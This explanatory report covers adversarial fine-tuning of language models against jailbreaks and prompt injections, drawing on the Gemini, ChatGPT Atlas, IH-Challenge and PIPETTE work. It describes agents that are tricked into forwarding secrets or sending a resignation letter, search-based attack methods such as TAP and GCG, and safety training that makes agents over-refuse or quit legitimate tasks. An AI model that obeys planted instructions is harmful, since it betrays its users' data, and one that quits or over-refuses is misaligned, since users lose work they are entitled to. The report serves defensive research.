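# Adversarial fine-tuning with rotated adversaries and curricula

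## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and when is its result general?

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of an AI model on inputs chosen because they make it fail. Developers of large language models use it mostly against two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source without the authority to give them. The injection is indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads on somebody's behalf. Developers can also take inputs from tests for misaligned behaviour, which give the model an opportunity to act against its developer's intent without involving an outside attacker.

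The method grew out of work on image classifiers. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who trained neural networks on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples, which are images that the network mislabels because of changes a person would hardly notice. A known weakness since the method's beginning is that a model may learn to resist the attacks in its training data and little else.

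### The loop, in one email assistant

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who regularly asks Gemini, Google's language model, to summarise unread email. Gemini calls a tool that fetches the messages. One contains an attacker's instruction to forward the user's private emails to the attacker's address. The model receives the user's request and the fetched messages as one stretch of text and does not reliably separate instructions from data. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it uses the tool for sending mail to forward the private emails.

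Repairing this takes four steps. First, the Google DeepMind team used search programs to write malicious messages and refine them against Gemini 2.0, in synthetic conversations that contained invented passport numbers and other secrets. Second, the team recorded the failures, counting a message as successful only if Gemini called the sending function with the attacker's address and the secret. In this report, a stressor is an attack, prompt or scenario that produces a failure in an evaluation, and the adversary is whatever generates the attacks (a person, an algorithm or another model). Third, the team paired successful attacks with responses that ignore the planted text and finish the summary, and used the pairs in training Gemini 2.5.

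The last step is the retest, and its result depended heavily on whether the attacks were optimised against the old model or the new one. When the team replayed attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. When it ran the search programs afresh against Gemini 2.5, the best message they found still worked in 53.6% of test conversations with the email tool, and in 94.6% with a calendar tool that the team had kept out of training. The same kind of search had scored 99.8% and 100% on Gemini 2.0. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which Shi and colleagues think made some attacks easier.

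### The objective behind the loop

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \text{and training seeks} \quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

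Here $W$ is the worst loss that an adversary can cause on one example, and the training objective on the right includes it. An image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The adversary adds a change $\delta$ to the image, choosing from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$ the one that makes the loss largest. Finding this inner maximum is the same as attacking the model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum means that training searches for parameters that make this average as small as possible.

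For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is typically a small box around the original, in which no pixel may change by more than, say, 8/255 of its range. If the worst-case loss over this box is small, no change inside it fools the classifier. This guarantee does not cover changes outside the box.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points for several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Even in this simple setting, the strongest attacks they tested reduced their best networks'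 accuracy to 89% on handwritten digits and to only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

In the language-model version of the formula, $x$ is a conversation, $\delta$ is any text the attacker controls, and $L$ is some measure of bad behaviour. This version has several problems, which *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

Text is discrete, so a program cannot change a word by one per cent as it can a pixel's brightness, and gradient methods are much less effective. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as close to random, and note that human attackers were still finding worse failures than the automated methods. An adversary in the training loop may therefore fall well short of the maximum in the formula.

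Deciding whether an answer is harmful also takes judgment, unlike checking whether a label is wrong, and the judge is usually another language model. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a model can give many different responses, so a proper evaluation has to compare distributions of responses. The email case avoids most of these problems with judges because the assistant either sent the secret or did not. But a yes-or-no outcome doesn't show a search program whether it is getting closer to success, so for one of their attacks Shi and colleagues had to use the number of edits separating the model's output from the function call the attacker wanted.

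Jailbreaks have no natural set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, and this difference from image attacks matters most for generality. The right answer for an image depends on the input (turning a cat into a dog and getting the label "dog" is no attack), so it makes sense to allow only changes that leave the picture recognisably the same. Harmful help, by contrast, is wrong whatever text came before it, and the attacker may write anything. Training therefore can't give a guarantee over a natural $\mathcal{S}$, and in practice developers train against whatever attacks they could gather.

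### What counts as a successful attack

A threat model specifies what a test covers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the criteria for success, a distribution over the attacker's possible goals, and the conditions the attacker works under. In the email case, the attack succeeds if the model makes the function call, and the goals are the kinds of secret to steal. The attacker can write an email and query the model, but doesn't know the secret or the earlier conversation.

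The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which the attack achieves its goal, and the two rates can differ greatly. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, and the attacker gets 392 attempts at each task and needs only one success, the rate per task is $1-0.99^{392}$, about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison, criticised by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one method got the best of 392 responses per task and its rival got a single response. The Gemini figures are calculated differently. The researchers took the best message from each search and reported the share of test conversations in which it worked.

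The judge's errors also distort the measured rate. If the judge correctly flags a share $t$ of true successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, a true rate of $\alpha$ is measured on average as $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Fine-tuning can change the style of a model's answers, and with it the judge's errors, so part of a measured drop after fine-tuning may come from the judge.

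A static attack is written in advance and not changed in response to the model under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against the defended model, using knowledge of the defence or repeated queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access: complete knowledge of the model's internals, its outputs with their probabilities, or the generated text alone. Its adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the adaptive attackers are small language models, each trained with reinforcement learning against one pairing of model and defence.

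A defence can look stronger than it is even when it is tested against an adaptive attacker. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0, and the static version of the attack did better than the adaptive one in 8 of the 24 pairings. They suspect that the defended model was just as breakable in these cases but gave the adaptive attack's search a poor signal to follow, which is a reason to report both results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving testers full knowledge of the defences to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

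These rates mean little without a check for over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything resists every attack. Over-refusal means refusing or abandoning legitimate tasks, often as a side effect of safety training, and milder forms are harder to spot. For example, one of the more effective defences for Gemini 2.0 was a warning in the prompt against exposing private information, but this could obstruct a user who wants the assistant to send such information to someone they trust. The team reported that the retrained Gemini 2.5 ranked highly on a public chatbot leaderboard. That ranking is reassuring about general quality, but it is weak evidence of whether the assistant drops legitimate email tasks.

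### Five tests of generality

"The model is now robust" can mean at least five things, listed here from the least demanding to the most.

| Test | What differs from training | Example with the email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New samples | Only the individual attacks; the adversary is the same | The same search program writes fresh malicious emails |
| New attacker | The person, algorithm or model that writes the attacks | A human tester writes emails with the same kinds of pretext |
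| New technique | The kind of manipulation | Training had open commands; the new emails present the theft as a routine step in the user's own task |
| New task domain | The tools, data or setting | The planted text arrives in a calendar invitation |
| Adaptive attacker | The attacker works against the retrained model itself | The search starts again on the retrained assistant and keeps what works |

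Resisting new samples from the same attacker shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples, but often not much more. Attacker models are prone to mode collapse, where they repeat one successful technique in different words, so a thousand new samples may amount to one attack. Testing with a new attacker avoids relying on the technique the first one repeated, but the new attacker may still use techniques the model has already seen.

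To test whether robustness carries over to new techniques and new domains, developers need held-out attacks, which are attacks they keep out of training. But they can only hold out techniques and domains they already know, and some techniques appear when models gain new abilities. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions "many-shot" jailbreaking, which fills a long input with hundreds of harmful demonstrations and so could not have worked on models that only accept short inputs.

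The order in the table is a rough guide. The replayed attacks that scored 18% on Gemini 2.5 tested a new domain, since they involved five tools absent from its adversarial training. But a fresh search for attacks on the familiar email tool was far more effective. The calendar result suggests that combining a new domain with an adaptive attacker makes a harder test than either alone.

### A worked example

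In a hypothetical example, attacks A and B each succeed in 60% of attempts before fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes the model only on A. Afterwards, A succeeds in 2% of attempts and B in 45%.

Against A the improvement is 58 percentage points. Against B it is 15. The share that carried over is 15/58, or about 26%.

If a developer publishes only the fall in A's success rate from 60% to 2%, the report is accurate but nearly useless for predicting an attack. Attackers who find A blocked can switch to B, which succeeds 45% of the time. With three independent attempts, an attacker using B gets through with probability $1-0.55^3$, about 83%, compared with roughly 6% for one who stays with A. The average of the two rates, 23.5%, describes neither attacker. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) describes a gap between the failures that developers identify, such as A, and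 those they did not foresee, of which B is a small sample.

The 26% depends on the two attacks starting from the same success rate. If B had fallen from 20% to 5%, the drop would still be 15 points, but three quarters of B's successes would be gone. This share is also noisy. If the 45% comes from 100 attempts, its margin of error is about ten points either way, which alone would put the share anywhere from roughly 9% to 43%. A model that learned to refuse everything would score 100%, so the figure should be reported with a measure of over-refusal.

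### Two proposed remedies

Adversary rotation means changing which adversary, or which mixture of adversaries, the model faces during training. The min-max formula motivates rotation because a single adversary finds only some of the worst inputs. Mądry and colleagues describe training against several as a more exhaustive approximation of the formula's inner maximum. Bai and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with an early form for image classifiers, which took its adversarial images from several models instead of one. In self-play, the adversary changes continuously because attacker and defender both learn from their contests as they train.

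A curriculum is a rule that sets the order or strength of attacks as training proceeds. Developers use one because starting with very strong attacks may make the model overfit to them. In 2018, Cai and colleagues proposed a curriculum for image classifiers that starts with a gradient attack of only a few steps and adds steps once the classifier reaches high accuracy against the current attack. The number of steps controls the attack's strength. Text attacks have no equivalent setting, so a developer who wants to order them from weak to strong must first choose a measure of strength, which could be the length of the search that produced the attack, its success rate against the current model, or the skill of the person who wrote it.

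## How do failures found in testing become training data?

Before a developer can use rotation or a curriculum to choose which attacks a model trains on, they have to turn failed tests into training examples. A failed test only shows something the model should not have done on one input, so the developer also has to specify what it should have done. The training set also needs enough ordinary tasks that the model does not learn to treat everything as an attack.

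### From a failed test to a training example

Developers collect failures differently for training than for measurement. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference for attacker models, which are language models trained to write prompt injections. A developer measuring resistance uses only the finished attacker and discards what it wrote during its training, while one collecting training data keeps every attack that worked at any point in that training. Each stored record holds the user's task, the attacker's task and the planted text, so the developer can rebuild the situation later.

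The developer then has to confirm that the failure is real. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so one success is weak evidence. Suppose a developer tries every attack once and keeps those that worked. An attack that works 30% of the time may be kept, but it will fail on a second try 70% of the time, even without any training in between. Some of the improvement measured on the kept attacks would then come from how the developer chose them. To avoid this, the developer can run each kept attack several more times on the old model and compare the new model with the success rate from those runs.

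A real failure can also be unsuitable for training because it comes from a weakness other than the one being tested. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe an OpenAI training dataset in which an attacker model tries to make another model break its instructions. They warn that the attacker can win by making the task too hard, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. The model then fails without the attacker having overridden its instructions, and training on the failure would teach it counting. Guo and colleagues therefore use only simple tasks. They also test each task's grader, a short Python program, on sample answers that should pass and others that should fail, then review the tasks manually.

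Duplicate attacks are hard to remove because mode collapse leaves many that use the same trick but share few words, and names, addresses and account numbers dominate most measures of text similarity. He et al. have a language model describe how each attack diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task, and then merge descriptions that are nearly the same.

The next step is to specify the desired behaviour. One easy method is to run the undefended model on the same task with the planted text removed, and use its output as the correct answer for the attacked version. Because this answer is in the model's own style, training on it should change little else in its behaviour. Another method is to leave the attack in place, warn the model about it, and keep the answers in which it resists the attack. A third is to use a grader to score the model's behaviour instead of writing a correct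 answer.

The content of the training answers also matters. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the PIPETTE group, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on two versions of the same kind of data. One version had plain answers, and the other had answers with a reasoning step that checked whether the next action followed from the user's request. Static attacks unseen in training succeeded in 33.3% of test cases before fine-tuning, 19.6% after fine-tuning on plain answers and 4.2% after fine-tuning on answers with the check. The share of attack-free tasks that the model completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5% with plain answers and to 54.6% with the check.

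Developers mix in ordinary data to limit that loss. Guo and colleagues add a small set of general tasks, such as tool use and writing, and the PIPETTE team adds attack-free versions of its agent tasks. General material may not be enough, though. If every email in the training set that contains a command is malicious, a model can score perfectly by distrusting all commands in emails, including a colleague's request to send the slides by Friday. The training set therefore also needs harmless inputs that look like attacks.

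### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a written answer. In the version that He and colleagues use in *PIPETTE*, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\right]$$

where $H'_t$ is everything the agent has read up to step $t$, including the planted text, $a_t$ is the action the undefended model took at that step when the text was absent, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$ is the probability that the model now gives to this action. The method needs a good answer for every attack. In return it gives a dense signal, because every token of the answer (a word or piece of a word) contributes to the loss. But the recorded answer shows only one good path. Once the model departs from it, the data contain nothing about how to recover. He and colleagues suspect that this is how fine-tuned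 agents drift into abandoning tasks whenever harmless data contain something phrased as a command.

Preference optimisation needs two answers to the same attacked input, a good one and a bad one, and trains the model to favour the good one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, examine its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), as used in Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defended model. The good answer $y_w$ follows the user and the bad answer $y_l$ follows the planted text. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(m)$, where

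$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x')} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x')}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked input, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula keeps the new model close to the old one. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so a pair that already has a large $m$ hardly changes the model.

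The tie to the old model normally protects general ability. Chen and colleagues argue that for prompt injection, it ties the new model to the behaviour the developer wants to remove. They therefore compute the two $\pi_0$ terms on the clean input $x$ instead of the attacked input $x'$, since a perfectly secure model would answer as if the planted text were not there.

Suppose, for example, that $\beta = 0.1$ and the old model prefers the bad answer by 20 units of log-probability on the attacked input. Partway through training, the new model gives the two answers equal probability. Under DPO, $m = 0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the update weight is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, so training on this pair has nearly stopped while the model is still as likely to obey the attacker as the user. If the old model prefers the good answer by 40 units on the clean input, the changed formula gives $m = 0.1 \times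 (0 - 40) = -4$ and a weight of about 0.98. In tests with three adaptive attacks, Chen and colleagues found that, with training attacks of the same strength, the change cut attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a grader scores them. No one has to write an answer, but the developer needs a working simulation of the task and a grader the model cannot fool. PIPETTE uses a common variant that samples a group of attempts at each attacked task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward, which happens when an attack always fails or always succeeds. The signal is also sparse, because each attempt gets only one number for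 a whole sequence of actions.

*PIPETTE* compares supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two small open models and two collections of attacks. In all four combinations, the supervised version resisted attacks better but completed fewer tasks. The most effective of three unseen attacks succeeded on 12.5% to 20% of test tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 25% to 47.5% after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of attack-free tasks before training, about 16% after supervised fine-tuning and 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning. Some of the supervised models' resistance may therefore come from rarely completing tasks at all. The attack success rates are based on only 40 tasks, so a single task changes them by 2.5 percentage points.

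### Why rewarding resistance alone teaches the model to quit

A model can refuse a jailbreak outright, because the request itself is the problem. In an indirect prompt injection, the user has asked for something legitimate and still wants it done. He and colleagues therefore use a reward with two parts:

$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}} \times (1 - \Phi_{\text{adv}})$$

$\Phi_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. On data without an attack, the reward is $\Phi_{\text{user}}$. A reward for resistance alone would be $1 - \Phi_{\text{adv}}$. An agent that stops working before completing either task would get 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

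| What the email assistant does | Resistance alone | Two-part reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises the mail, ignores the planted command | 1 | 1 |
| Summarises the mail and forwards the secret | 0 | 0 |
| Forwards the secret, writes no summary | 0 | 0 |
| Stops without doing either | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant quits on a share $q$ of attempts. When it carries on, it obeys the attacker 20% of the time, completes the user's task safely 60% of the time, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If only resistance is rewarded, the average reward is $q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8 + 0.2q$, which rises with $q$ and is highest when the assistant always quits. The same holds for any agent that sometimes falls for an attack when it carries on but never does after quitting. Quitting is also easier to learn than telling instructions from data. With the two-part reward, the average is $0.6(1-q)$, which falls as the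 assistant quits more often.

Multiplying the parts is safer than adding them. With a sum, an assistant that writes the summary but leaks the secret would earn 1 point, the same as one that quits, so training would not favor quitting, the harmless failure, over leaking.

The two-part reward removes the incentive to quit but does little to teach the agent what to do instead. An agent that ignores the attack and then stops halfway earns 0, the same as one that hands over the secret. The Llama losses above occurred under this reward, and He and colleagues think its lack of detail is one possible cause. Their own method adds a score for each token the agent writes.

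### Gemini 2.5

The Gemini report by Shi and colleagues describes nearly the whole pipeline at the scale of a commercial model. The team used three search programs to find attacks. In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes a malicious message, the target returns the probability that it will make the attacker's function call, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam search starts from a plain request for the secret, appends random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP) branches into many rewordings and drops the unpromising ones, using only the target's visible output. All three worked well on the undefended Gemini 2.0, and finding a highly successful message cost less than $10.

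These programs find only a handful of working messages per run, too few for a training set. The team therefore had another model adapt these messages to new scenarios, which produced many thousands of successful attacks. The team then placed the attacks in synthetic conversations with varied tools, topics and secrets.

To get correct responses, the team reran each successful attack with a warning in the prompt not to expose private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier that could not see the planted text then compared each response with the user's request, and the team dropped responses that did not carry out the request faithfully. The training examples omit the warning, so the model learns to act as if it were there. The team used these examples for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning, which needs no example responses.

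Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had only replayed old attacks. The figures below come from fresh searches against each model. They show the share of test conversations in which each program's best message extracted a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
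| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is the average drop in percentage points. Most of it comes from beam search, whose random strings nearly stopped working. Its success rate fell by 85 points on average, while the rates for the two attacks that write ordinary language fell by an average of 29. A real attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the TAP row is the most relevant for planning a defence. TAP also needed no more queries than before to find its best message (2,160 for the email tool, against 2,700 on Gemini 2.0). The actor-critic attack's success rate fell more on the unfamiliar calendar tool than on email, while TAP's fell far less, so the table doesn't clearly show whether the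 training carried over to new tools.

Gemini 2.5's greater general ability is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The team had tested successive Gemini versions since early 2024, and robustness had not improved in step with ability. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark of 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, also finds that greater capability alone does not make a model robust.

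There is less evidence on side effects. Shi and colleagues cite the model's high leaderboard ranking as a counterexample to the belief that adversarial training always makes models worse. The ranking rules out a large general loss, but detecting a smaller one would require comparing the same model trained with and without the adversarial data, which the report doesn't do.

The team also tested the fine-tuned model, Gemini 2.5, with the warning added back. On the calendar task, TAP succeeded in 10.8% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Most of the protection in this test came from the warning. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should be one layer of defence among several.

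### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs continuously on a released product. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write prompt injections against this agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

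In one attack found during testing, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. This is efficient because a model has little to learn from an attack it already resists. However, an attack that is dropped from training once the model resists it could start working again after later updates. Replaying old attacks on each new version would detect this. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it adds techniques it sees real attackers use to this process.

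By December 2025, a version trained this way had reached all Atlas users. The announcement doesn't report the attack success rate before or after training, the amount of training data, results on held-out attacks, how often the agent abandons legitimate tasks, or the agent's training objective. It is good evidence that a company runs such a loop in production, but it doesn't show how much the loop helps.

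### IH-Challenge

OpenAI published much more about IH-Challenge. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, a rule for deciding which instruction wins when two conflict. The system message ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user, and text returned by tools. The model should follow an instruction only when it is compatible with all higher-ranking ones. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both attempts by a low-ranking source to override a higher one, so the same rule covers both.

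Each task in the dataset has a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a certain PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a Python grader. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It writes a message, tests it on the current version of the model, checks the grader's result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The attacker isn't trained, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against a model that is improving. Guo and colleagues excluded jailbreaks from the training tasks because no simple program can grade them, and relied on the skill learned from the other tasks carrying over to jailbreaks.

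One of the four task families addresses over-refusal. It consists of harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and refusing them counts as failure.

Guo and colleagues used the dataset to fine-tune GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Average robustness over 16 test sets, measured as the share of prompts on which the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved on attack types absent from training. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set of static prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test that includes such injections. It stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages.

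In the harder test, 127 paid people attacked the models and could revise their attacks. The bounty for each combination of model and task type was usually $510, shared among those who succeeded. They succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the fine-tuned one, although they made more attempts on the fine-tuned model (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33). When the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished model, its success rate started low and rose steadily.

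The score for not refusing harmless requests rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on tasks like those in training. It fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on a separate dataset, which is the more informative result because the model had not trained on that dataset. Science and mathematics scores held steady. The training also had drawbacks. The rate at which the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

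Guo and colleagues removed the over-refusal family from the dataset and trained again. Average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, and the safety score also rose. But the over-refusal score fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who looked only at robustness would have picked the worse dataset. When the researchers also removed the simplest family, in which the model has to obey a single instruction, helpfulness recovered to 0.751. This suggests that the easy tasks had been teaching the model to refuse, perhaps because many involve secrets and banned words, where saying nothing earns the reward.

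### Keeping the test out of the training data

A test estimates how often a model fails on some kind of attack. Once a developer trains the model on the failures found, the result also depends on how well the model learned those particular items, so a low failure rate could reflect either robustness or memorization. Developers usually guard against this by reserving some attacks before training starts and scoring the final model only on those.

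A random split between training and test data is not enough. In a collection like Gemini's, where a model turned a handful of messages into thousands, a random half of the variants would have close relatives in the other half. The developer should therefore remove duplicates first and then reserve whole families of attacks, or whole tools, for testing. Shi and colleagues separated tools, conversation histories and secrets between training and test. The PIPETTE team went further by using different benchmarks for the two, and it excluded from the evaluation any test-benchmark attacks it had used to prepare the models. Guo and colleagues built their fixed test set from reserved tasks and generated its attacks against a reserved version of the model.

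Each split removes only some of the overlap between training and test data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini team used the same three search programs to produce training attacks and to test the trained model. The team's figures therefore cover new tools and new searches, but not new search methods.

A reserved set also becomes less reliable with reuse, even if no one trains on it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 reserved attacks, and each version has a true failure rate of 20%. By chance, the measured rates will typically differ from 20% by about 4 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score around 12% or 13%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the reported failure rate will be 7 or 8 points too low. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer can test the chosen version once on a second reserved set. Those attacks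 can then go into the next round of training, and the developer has to find new ones to reserve.

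## Why does training against one attack give a narrow defence?

Developers reserve whole families of attacks for testing because robustness to one family often doesn't carry over to another. Researchers first measured this on image classifiers. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs from 100 classes, each network against one type of attack, then tested every network against five types at six or seven strengths each. Three of the types change pixel values and limit either the largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$), the total change ($L_1$), or the square root of the summed squared changes ($L_2$). A fourth alters the components that JPEG compression works with. The fifth, the elastic attack, moves pixels around as if stretching the picture.

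Training against strong elastic attacks made networks better at resisting those attacks but worse at resisting all four other types. Networks trained against $L_2$ attacks did slightly worse against $L_\infty$ attacks than networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, but better against every other type. Such comparisons depend on matching the attacks' strengths, and Kang and colleagues showed that a badly chosen range of strengths makes some types look stronger than they are. They therefore kept to conclusions that hold however the strengths are matched.

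At least four causes can make a defence narrow. The model may learn to recognise superficial features of the attack. Training may make the attack's search fail while leaving the weakness in place, which researchers call gradient masking. The model may fit its particular training examples too closely, which is called robust overfitting. Or the training attacks may cover too little of the space of harmful requests. Several of these causes can affect the same model, and they need different remedies.

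### Surface marks of the attack

A surface mark is anything that accompanies the attacks in the training data but doesn't make them harmful. If every planted command in an email assistant's training data were in capital letters, the assistant could score perfectly by ignoring text in capitals.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network against their $L_1$ attack, which has a setting that controls how many pixels it changes at each step. When they kept this setting constant, the network overfitted and did not become generally robust. Choosing the setting at random for each attack solved the problem. The type of attack and the size of the allowed change stayed the same, so the network must have relied on something specific to the fixed setting.

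However, networks do not use every mark available to them. Rotating an image leaves black pixels at its edges, and a classifier could use them to tell rotated images from images with added noise, then treat each kind separately. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, but their network trained on both did not reach it. A developer who finds an obvious mark in the training data therefore still has to test whether the model uses it.

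For language models, the early evidence comes from R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a training method that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*. R2D2 trained the model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search program that uses the model's gradients to find odd-looking text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Because GCG took 20 minutes to write one attack, the team kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them as the model changed. At each of 500 training steps, the program refined eight attacks from the pool against the current model, then updated the model to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The updates also included ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. Every 50 steps, the program restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

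The table compares the trained model with Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base model but didn't receive this training. The figures are attack success rates on the benchmark's test requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, run against the model itself | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| GCG text optimised on other models | 60.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain harmful request, no attack | 67.8% | 15.0% |
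| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| Rewording by a language model, no feedback | 61.2% | 7.1% |
| Stochastic few-shot (rewording with feedback) | 63.7% | 43.1% |
| PAIR (rewording with feedback) | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP (rewording with feedback) | 67.8% | 61.9% |

Zephyr complied with two thirds of plain harmful requests, so part of R2D2's gain came from learning to refuse at all. R2D2 refused most plain harmful requests, which contain none of GCG's odd text, so it did more than learn to spot that text. Its defence failed when an attacker model could reword the request in ordinary language and use the result of each attempt to improve the next. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training may need several diverse attacks.

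The model may have learned to recognise GCG attacks and bluntly worded requests. The results could also mean that the training attacks covered too little, because a pool of 180 attacks from one program contains few of the ways to ask for something harmful. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that changes the surface features but keeps the requests the same, as Tramèr and Boneh's change of setting did for images.

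### Gradient masking

Many attack programs follow gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the loss. A model can defeat such a program by making the gradients uninformative, but the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who searches another way can find them.

Tramèr and Boneh explained how this happens on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They trained a network against $L_\infty$ attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The network kept 78.1% accuracy against a gradient-based $L_2$ attack, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell to 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which stays within the same $L_2$ limit but uses only the network's decisions.

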